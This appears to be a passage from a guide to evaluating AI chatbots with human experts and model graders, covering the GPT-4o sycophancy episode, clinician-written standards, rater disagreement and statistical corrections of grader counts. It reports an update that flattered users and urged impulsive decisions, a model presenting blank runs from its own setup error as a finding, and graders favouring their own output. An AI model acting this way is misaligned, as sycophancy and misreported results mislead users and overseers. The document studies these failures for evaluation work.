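- **Noticing.** Someone who knows the product or the field may sense a problem that nobody has named yet.
- **Knowing the field's standards.** A psychologist knows which reassuring phrases can make an anxious person worse.
- **Authority.** The shop's head of customer service can decide that the chatbot should apologise for a late parcel even when the courier is at fault. A model can suggest that rule, but it can't commit the shop to it.

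One person rarely covers all three. A psychologist has no say in the shop's policy on apologies, and the head of customer service may know little about grief.

### Testers who felt that something was off

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of check:

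- Automated evaluations covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat quality and personality.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for help that the model might give to malicious users.
- In a small trial, some users received the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.
- Experienced staff who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks".

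The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release evaluations tracked it. The company had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and it released the model.

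By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that this was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the user trial looks good.

The testers had sensed a problem without naming it. A grader would have needed a question to answer, and nobody had written one about sycophancy. Open coding starts from raw observations, such as a note that the tone had changed for the worse.

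The episode is weaker evidence for expert testers than it may seem. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have built a grader for it in advance without special insight. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, writes that odd-seeming models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers had doubts about half of all releases, OpenAI could have learned little from their doubts about this one.

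The user trial is easier to fault. People are poor judges of flattery aimed at them. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes favoured agreeable answers. The trial relied on the same kind of rating, so whatever that training had produced was likely to score well.

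### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

Noticing is hard to test in an experiment, but knowledge of a field's standards is easier to test. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 requests for advice in their own field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts chose the better answer overall, compared the two on narrower points such as accuracy or clarity, and explained their choices. GPT-4 then made the same comparisons as a grader, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert.

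| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Choosing answers at random would match the experts half the time, so GPT-4 did only a little better than chance. But dietitians also disagree with each other. In 100 comparisons, two dietitians would disagree on about 25, and GPT-4 acting as an expert would disagree with a dietitian on about 32.

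The study is also too small to measure that gap well. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests each is a share of 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on one question in each field. The 95% confidence interval for 64% would run from about 45% to 80%, which includes the dietitians' agreement with one another.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice of this kind and tended to praise answers for following the instructions and including details.

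GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The experts wanted short, simple answers that a client could absorb, and one psychologist pointed out that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone without the experts' training could easily prefer the longer answer too. The model and the experts agreed more on other matters, such as whether an answer encouraged the person to see a professional.

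GPT-4 is now an old model, and current graders would probably catch more of the medical errors. Szymanski and colleagues also asked it for preferences without giving it a rubric written by dietitians or psychologists. The results therefore show that a general-purpose grader can miss a profession's standards, but they do not show how well it would apply those standards if an expert wrote them down.

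In a follow-up, ten members of the public in each field picked the better answers. They agreed with GPT-4 more when it used the ordinary prompt than when it acted as an expert. Szymanski and colleagues had suspected that models lean towards lay preferences because companies train them largely on ratings from non-experts. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Testing a grader for health advice against crowdworkers therefore requires care, since high agreement might only mean that both overlook the same problems.

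### Clinicians who write the standard

Six months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described a project that gave clinicians a much larger role. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with one or more parts of the work, which included writing ideal responses to difficult messages, analysing or rating the models' responses, and giving general guidance.

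OpenAI wrote taxonomies for psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. These are broader than the lists of failure modes described so far, because each one explains how to recognise a sensitive conversation and what good and bad responses look like. For example, if a frightened person says aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should take their distress seriously without agreeing with the claim. External mental health and safety experts reviewed the definitions, and the company used the finished taxonomies to train the model and track its behaviour.

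OpenAI then estimated how often such conversations occur:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figure for suicide-related messages uses a wider definition than the figure for users because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Out of every million weekly users, about 700 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially because small differences in method have a large effect on counts of something so rare.

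These percentages describe users and don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of responses that fell short of the taxonomies by 65% to 80% in recent real use. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still received a poor response.

### Two results that cannot check each other

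Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. Separately, graders scored the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Both methods found an improvement, so they appear to confirm the same result independently. The last column below shows the graders' scores in the same form as the clinicians' results.

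| | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Graders: acceptable responses, August GPT-5 and October GPT-5 | Implied fall in unacceptable responses since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% and 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% and 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% and 97% | 94% |

The clinicians found the largest improvement in self-harm and suicide, where the graders measured the smallest. This difference alone is not a reason to distrust either result, because the baselines were different. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the graders compared it with the August 15 version of GPT-5.

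Suppose the clinicians would fault 50 of every 100 responses from GPT-4o and 30 from the new model, a fall of 40%. The improvement since August would be 63% if they would fault 80 from the August model, but only 25% if they would fault 40. The clinicians' published results are compatible with both figures, so they can't show whether the graders are too generous, too strict or about right.

The choice of conversations makes the graders' figures even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the new mental health and emotional reliance tests were built around cases its existing models handled badly. A model can fail a conversation partly by bad luck, so a different model will tend to score higher on a test made up of those failures even if it is no better overall.

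A proper check would have clinicians and graders label the same responses from the same two models, without knowing which model wrote each one. OpenAI could then calculate the graders' sensitivity and specificity, and compare the improvement measured by the graders with the improvement measured by the clinicians. The clinicians would also need to be free to disagree with the taxonomies. A grader can show that a model follows OpenAI's written standard, but if the standard is wrong, a model trained to meet it will get a high score for giving bad advice.

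### When the expert also sets the standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has argued for more subjective tests of AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. When it tests models on its own work, its staff know the standard and have the authority to set it.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe such a test, which the organisation ran in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get, but only one attempt per task and no human help.

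In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded models' work against a rubric based on what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but the paper still counts every task as failed because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

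In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these blank results as an important finding about the models' abilities. The report had the key finding expected of a research report, and a reader had to understand the experiment to see that the finding came from a setup mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one.

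*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But when models were graded by hand on Epoch's work in a newer round in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee.

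This is good evidence that a benchmark index can miss differences that matter to an employer, but weaker evidence that only people could have found them. The hand grading and the index used different tasks as well as different graders, so a model grader with Epoch's rubric might have found the same gap. Averages over a small set of tasks can also change a lot when one or two go badly.

Still, one reason Hong gives for Epoch not to leave this grading to models is that they preferred their own output to better human work. Selvam and Ghosh found that models caught factual errors in their own answers about as often as other models did. Self-preference may be a bigger problem when models are judging quality and no source passage can settle the question.

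The round also shows why authority matters. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not of an employee. Whether that counts as a success depends on which standard Epoch needs, and a grader can't tell this from the analysis.

### If the experts disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A sceptic could conclude that a grader has no correct answer to match, and that a company hiring clinicians is paying a lot for opinions. If GPT-4 disagrees with a dietitian only slightly more often than another dietitian does, a newer and cheaper grader may be just as useful as a dietitian.

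The clinicians' agreement looks even worse after correcting for chance. If they marked half the responses as undesirable, agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they marked only a fifth as undesirable, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

The objection is stronger against using a single expert's labels as the truth when testing a grader than against using experts to find failures. The concerns of the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o were worth investigating whether or not their colleagues agreed. Disagreement also doesn't make all opinions equal. Two psychologists may differ on how much detail an anxious reader can take and still both reject a diagnosis based on two vague symptoms.

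A simple way to deal with disagreement is to keep every rating and report the spread. Suppose five clinicians each read the same 200 responses:

| Rule for counting a response as a failure | Responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five clinicians fault it | 6 | 3% |
| At least three fault it | 16 | 8% |
| At least one faults it | 44 | 22% |

If the company publishes only the majority figure of 8%, readers can't see that the clinicians were unanimous on just six responses. The full spread of judgments also helps people decide when to act. For messages about suicide, one clinician's objection may be reason enough to review a response, while for wordiness the company might wait for a majority.

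The spread can also show where the rubric is unclear. If most of the split votes concern when to mention a crisis line, the clinicians can discuss that question and agree on a rule. The rule will remove some of the disagreement, although they may have to relabel earlier responses because of criteria drift.

### Telling disagreement from mistakes

Two clinicians may give different labels because they hold different views, or because one was tired and missed a sentence. Guerdan and colleagues separate these causes from a third, which is that a person may find both answers reasonable but have to choose one. They write the relation as:

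O = F(Eθ)

For a given item, θ is the share of people who would hold each view after careful thought. E is the chance that a careless mistake turns one view into another. F describes how people choose when they find more than one answer reasonable, and O is the resulting share of people who give each answer. An evaluator normally sees only O, and the same O can come from very different views.

A rough calculation suggests that carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians. If every response had one right label and the clinicians made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would have to mislabel between 13% and 18% of the responses for them to agree only 71% to 77% of the time. That is a lot for specialists making a yes-or-no judgement in their own field.

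A company can check this by asking each clinician to relabel some of the same responses a few weeks later. A clinician who reverses many of their labels was probably careless or undecided the first time. If two clinicians repeat their own labels and still contradict each other, they probably hold different views, and averaging their labels would hide a disagreement that someone has to resolve.

Guerdan and colleagues assume that every rater makes mistakes at the same rate. This simplifies the mathematics, but real panels often include one careless rater. Labelling the same items twice would also help identify that person.

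### How a forced choice can pick the wrong grader

When two answers to a question both seem reasonable, people and graders may choose differently between them, which can distort a test of the grader. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the shop's chatbot replies only that delivery can take seven days, as stated at checkout. The shop asks 100 people whether the reply is rude, and asks each of two graders the same question 100 times.

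| | People | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "rude" is reasonable | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Only "not rude" is reasonable | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Both are reasonable | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Answers "rude" when forced to choose one | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Includes "rude" when allowed to choose both | 70 | 70 | 40 |

Grader A accepts exactly the same answers as reasonable that people do. It differs only in how often it chooses "rude" when both answers seem reasonable: people choose it a quarter of the time, and grader A three quarters of the time. Grader B never treats the reply as ambiguous.

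In an ordinary yes-or-no test, grader B looks perfect because it answers "rude" exactly as often as people do, so the shop would choose it over grader A. If everyone could select both answers, the shop would choose grader A. Guerdan and colleagues show that the grader that looks best when everyone must pick one answer can be among the worst once the evaluator allows for ambiguity. Such mismatches help explain why the usual method selected a much worse grader in their test on toxic comments.

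The form of the question also changes the count. The shop might treat a reply as a failure when at least half of the people consider "rude" a reasonable description. Under that rule, this reply passes under forced choice, where 40% select "rude", but fails when people can select both descriptions, because 70% then include "rude". Over thousands of replies, the shop could report quite different rates of rudeness from the same conversations and opinions.

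Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The grader should have the same option. Their experiment used comments that ordinary people had rated for toxicity, so it doesn't show how much the change would help with clinical judgements, but it takes very little effort to try.

The shop would then have three groups of replies instead of two. If 4% are clearly rude and another 6% are borderline, the failure rate is either 4% or 10%, depending on whether the borderline replies count as failures. More labels would make both figures more precise, but the head of customer service would still have to decide which one to use.

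## How a grader's count is corrected and validated

Even after the shop has decided what counts as a failure, the share of conversations its grader flags will usually differ from the share that fail. Statisticians have two main ways to correct this count with human labels. One adjusts the flagged share using the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The other measures the grader's average error on a random sample and subtracts it. Both require people to read conversations, so the shop should check that the corrected count is better than one based on their labels alone.

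### From flags back to failures

The first correction starts from the earlier formula for the rate that a grader reports:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves the true rate on its own:

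true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, derives it in the same way.

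Suppose the shop's grader flags 800 of the week's 10,000 conversations, or 8%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%, so the estimate is:

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The numerator subtracts the 5% of conversations that the grader would flag even if none had failed. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it corrects for the failures that the grader misses. The corrected count is 400, half the raw count of 800. If 400 conversations failed, the grader would catch 320 of them and wrongly flag 480 of the other 9,600, which makes 800 flags.

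### Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity

The shop doesn't know the grader's exact error rates. It has to estimate them from human labels, and any mistake carries over into the corrected count. Rogan and Gladen's paper gave a formula for the resulting standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance:

standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J

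Here f is the flagged rate, r the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The grader has read n conversations, and people have labelled m₀ sound traces and m₁ failed ones. The table shows how much each part contributes when m₀ = 200 and m₁ = 50.

| Source of uncertainty | Traces | Standard error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which conversations the week happened to include | 10,000 | 0.4 points |
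| Specificity | 200 sound | 2.0 points |
| Sensitivity | 50 failed | 0.3 points |
| All three combined | | 2.0 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the range around the shop's 4% estimate is roughly 0% to 8%. Running the grader on another 100,000 conversations would hardly narrow that range.

Specificity matters so much because nearly all the conversations are sound, and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to every one of them. A difference of three traces in either direction would decide whether the shop thinks it has a small problem or a serious one. If the grader had passed 187 of the 200 sound traces instead of 190, the corrected rate would have been 2.0%, and if it had passed 193, the rate would have been 5.9%.

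The same thing happens in medicine. Edwards and colleagues correct rapid HIV test results from a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve women, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given 31 of 32 uninfected women a negative result. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people. One more false positive among those 32 would have put the corrected prevalence below zero, and one fewer would have raised it to 5.7%.

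*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to measure how much content breaks a platform's rules. Its designers base the number of human labels they buy mainly on how many harmless items they need.

Under the procedure that Husain and Shankar teach, the shop had 85 labels left for its final test. Even if 80 of those were for outputs without failures, uncertainty about the grader's specificity alone would add 3.1 points. A test set of that size can expose a bad grader, but it is much too small to correct a rate of 4%.

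### Intervals and the choice of labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns the Rogan-Gladen correction into a routine for AI evaluation. Its method calculates the interval with the formula above, but first adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to the labels behind each error rate, and about two imaginary flags and two imaginary passes to the main count. This stops the interval from becoming too narrow when a grader makes no mistakes on a small set of labels. For the shop's 250 labels, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to about 7.6%.

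Lee and colleagues tested the interval on simulated data with 1,000 outputs and 200 human labels. Their simulated grader caught 70% of the wrong answers and passed 90% of the right ones. The corrected 95% interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, across the whole range of scores. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except at the few scores where misses and false alarms cancelled out.

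They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between sound and failed traces:

sound labels / failed labels ≈ (1 / flagged rate − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate)

For the shop, this is 11.5 × √(0.05 / 0.20), or 5.75 sound traces for every failed one. Out of 400 labeled traces, 341 should be sound and 59 failed, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for an even split. A team first estimates the error rates for the rule by labeling a small pilot set, such as ten traces of each kind.

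Nobody knows which traces failed until someone has read them. If 4% of traces fail, a person would have to read about 1,475 random traces to find 59 failures. If the shop took the failures only from traces that the grader flagged, the grader's sensitivity would look like 100%, because it would have caught all of them by definition.

A random sample does about as well here. Among 400 random conversations, about 384 would be sound and 16 would have failed, and the standard error is again 1.6 points. When a failure is uncommon, the rule is therefore useful mainly for avoiding a calibration set that is half failures.

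### When human labels alone do better

If people are going to label 400 random conversations, the shop could count the failures among them. Sixteen failures would give an estimated failure rate of 4%, with a standard error of 0.98 percentage points. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs the same 400 labels plus a grader's verdicts on 10,000 conversations, yet its standard error is larger, at 1.6 points.

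Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. With many labels and an unlimited supply of grader verdicts, the corrected count is more precise than the human count only if:

r(1 − r) > [(1 − r) × sp(1 − sp) + r × se(1 − se)] / J²

For the shop, the left side is 0.038 and the right side is 0.092, so human labels are clearly better. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% for the grader to do better than human labels when half of all traces fail, which is the most favourable case for the grader. When 4% of traces fail, both must be nearly 97%.

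The researchers checked seven models on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Newer models may be accurate enough on more tasks, but a team must measure both error rates on its own task to find out.

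### Where the correction breaks down

The correction fails when a grader is no better than chance. Suppose a grader flags 8% of traces at random. It flags 8% of the failures and 8% of the sound traces, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and the formula divides by zero. The true failure rate can't be recovered from this grader's count, because it would flag 8% of traces whether all of them had failed or none had.

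A grader slightly better than chance is almost as useless as one at chance. If its sensitivity is 55% and its specificity is 50%, J is 0.05, and dividing by J multiplies any error in the flagged rate by 20. With 10,000 conversations, the flagged rate has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the corrected rate has a standard error of 10 points, before adding any uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

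The formula can also give impossible answers. If the shop's grader flagged 4% of conversations one week, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. A grader with 95% specificity should falsely flag about 5% of conversations even if none have failed. A flagged rate of 4% over 10,000 conversations therefore means that the assumed specificity is probably wrong, and rounding the corrected rate up to zero would hide this.

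The release check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing, which is a special case of performing no better than chance. Its sensitivity was 0% and its specificity was 100%, so the correction formula gives zero divided by zero, and any true rate would fit the result.

When a grader flags nothing, the result is informative only if human labels have shown how many failures the grader catches. If it catches 80% of failures and then flags none of 10,000 similar conversations, the rule of three puts the flagged rate below 0.03%, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.04%.

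### Measuring the grader's average error

The other approach skips sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for combining a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of a model's predictions. It makes no assumptions about how the predictions came about, so it works with any grader. If a failure counts as 1 and a sound trace as 0, the estimate is:

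true rate = grader's average on all traces + average of (human label − grader's label) on a random labelled sample

Suppose the grader flags 8% of the week's conversations, and an expert labels a random sample of 400. The expert finds 20 failures in the sample, or 5%, while the grader flags 36, or 9%. The grader's rate on the sample is 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the week is 8% − 4% = 4%.

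This differs from the expert's own 5% because the grader flagged 9% of the sample but 8% of the whole week, which suggests that the sample contained more failures than a typical 400 conversations. The method adjusts for that difference, but it can adjust too much, because much of the difference could come from false alarms instead of real failures.

With the shop's error rates, trusting the grader fully makes the estimate less precise. The plain method has a standard error of 1.20 points, compared with 0.98 for the human labels alone. The grader's label differs from the expert's on 5.6% of conversations, and only 4% of conversations fail, so the correction is noisier than the failure rate the shop wants to measure.

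*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a tuning number, λ, that sets how much weight the grader gets:

true rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all traces − grader's rate on the sample)

The estimate equals the human rate when λ = 0, matches the plain method when λ = 1, and falls between the two for values in between. The value that gives the smallest standard error depends on how strongly the grader's labels correlate with the human labels, and software estimates it from the labelled sample. For the shop it is about 0.38, so the estimate becomes 5% + 0.38 × (8% − 9%), or 4.6%. As a grader gets closer to chance, the best λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the human rate.

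The table compares the four estimates for a hypothetical case in which people label a random sample, the grader reads another 10,000 conversations, and the true rate is 4%.

| Method | Standard error with 400 labels | Typical 95% interval | Labels needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.56 points | 0.9% to 7.1% | 7,100 |
| Plain prediction-powered | 1.20 points | 1.7% to 6.3% | 2,900 |
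| Human labels alone | 0.98 points | 2.1% to 5.9% | 1,480 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.83 points | 2.4% to 5.6% | 1,090 |

With the tuned method, 400 labels give about as precise an estimate as 560 would without it. To get within one point either way, the shop needs 390 fewer labels, which saves about 32 hours of reading at five minutes per label, but someone still has to read for about 90 hours.

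### How the two approaches compare

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order in the table holds when people label a large random sample and the labels are yes or no. The tuned method then has a lower variance than the plain one, and the plain one has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. The tuned method also reaches the lowest variance that this kind of data allows, so another formula cannot get much more precision from the same labels.

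They then ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, up to about 200 human labels, and rather weak graders whose sensitivities and specificities ranged from 60% to 80%. The tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the plain ones. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

The researchers tested the methods on real data, using human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the graders. The researchers gave each method a random tenth of the votes and calculated 90% intervals for the share that Claude won, repeating this 1,000 times.

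| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered | 27–30 points |
| Plain prediction-powered | 35–44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points |

An interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer. The intervals from the raw grader counts were worse, because in three of the six pairings of grader and opponent they never contained the true share.

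The graders' verdicts seem to have added little or nothing to the precision of the tuned intervals, which look good only by comparison. A tenth of the votes came to between 41 and 49, and by the usual formula that many human votes would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide without any grader. In three of the six pairings the grader was close to chance, with a J of only 0.14, and in the other three J was between 0.31 and 0.46. With so few labels, estimating λ may even have reduced precision.

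The result also depends on a random sample of the conversations the shop wants to measure. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays valid if the failure rate changes after labelling, provided the grader's error rates stay the same. The ICML page for *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the approach based on a labelled sample as more reliable "often, though not always". For a single week's count with fresh random labels, the tuned method is the better choice.

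Correcting a grader takes a little more care when it gives scores instead of verdicts. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues had a grader sort outputs into three levels while the true quality was a continuous number. When the levels were unevenly spaced, calculating the average true quality at each level separately gave narrower intervals than using one multiplier for all of them.

### Why a grader may at most halve the labels

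A better grader would save more labels, but there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the best possible saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the grader's labels and the human ones. Even with unlimited grader verdicts, each human label can be worth at most this many:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The correlation for the shop's grader is 0.54, so each label is worth at most 1.4.

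Their main result applies to graders that are no better at their task than the model they grade. If a grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its own task, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Each human label is then worth at most two labels used without the grader, so no method of this kind can cut the team's labelling by more than half.

This limit applies to the shop. Its chatbot avoids wrongful refund promises in 96% of conversations, while the grader agrees with the expert on 94.4%. Because the grader makes mistakes more often than the chatbot does, its mistakes obscure much of what its grades could show about the chatbot's. If the failure occurred in 1% of conversations, a grader would have to agree with the expert on more than 99% of all conversations to avoid the limit.

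Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice exam questions and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except in one case, when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the exam questions it was often well below two. Earlier studies of prediction-powered methods had found that a grader rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%. The models are old, but the proof does not depend on their generation. A better grader helps only if it is also better relative to the system under test.

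The limit rests on several assumptions, and a team can get around it when one of them fails:

- **The grader is no more accurate than the system it grades.** Checking can be much easier than doing. The shop's grader answers one question with the refund policy in front of it, while the chatbot has to handle a whole conversation. If the grader caught 90% of failures and passed 99.5% of sound traces, it would agree with the expert 99.1% of the time, and each label could be worth 4.7. A small, cheap chatbot is also easier to out-grade than a leading model.
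- **People label a uniform random sample.** A team can instead divide the traces into groups and label more of those where the grader is unreliable. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on strong models, however, this rarely did better than a factor of two over human labelling with the same groups.
- **The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels.** A method that accepts a small bias, or that uses the content of each trace to predict the human label, falls outside the proof.

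If the grader makes fewer mistakes than the system, the limit rises in proportion. A grader with half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four.

### Getting a little more from each label

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias. Their method estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, but keeps each error rate within a plausible range calculated from the labelled traces. This prevents a few odd labels from pulling the estimate far off.

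On real data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Grouping the outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

If the range for an error rate excludes the true value, the result can be biased, and having the grader read more traces may not reduce that bias. When failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes most of the bias. At the shop's failure rate of 4%, a one-point error in specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate) biases the result 24 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity.

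Another idea is to decide during the work which traces people should label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this on news headlines, of which human annotators had marked 55% as misinformation. With three inexpensive models as graders, the new method needed 616 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, while the next best method needed 742.

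Its intervals are also "anytime-valid", meaning they remain reliable however often the team checks the results. The shop could therefore stop labelling once the interval was narrow enough, without the bias that comes from repeating an ordinary audit until the result looks good. Picking interesting traces and applying the ordinary formula doesn't give a team this benefit. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results.

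### Comparing two versions of a system

A company that updates its chatbot will want to reuse its old labels for the new version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, and had two larger models grade the answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

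| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | −13 points | −12 points |
| Rogan-Gladen with one shared set of labels | −33 points | −22 points |
| Tuned method with separate labels for each model | +15 points | +14 points |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared labels made the error much larger. Its 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong answer. This happened because both graders were far worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, so no single pair of error rates could be right for both. The tuned method with separate labels put the right model ahead but still exaggerated its lead.

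Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and checking whether the two values differ. A large difference is a good reason not to share labels, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing them is safe. On maths questions, J was moderate for both models, the differences in J could have been due to chance, and the two models were nearly tied. Correcting with shared labels still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

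High agreement doesn't remove the need for separate labels either. Dorner and colleagues calculate how far apart two systems must be before raw grader scores are certain to rank them correctly. If a team knows only that the grader agrees with people 94% of the time on each system, the gap must exceed 12 percentage points.

### A checklist for validating a count

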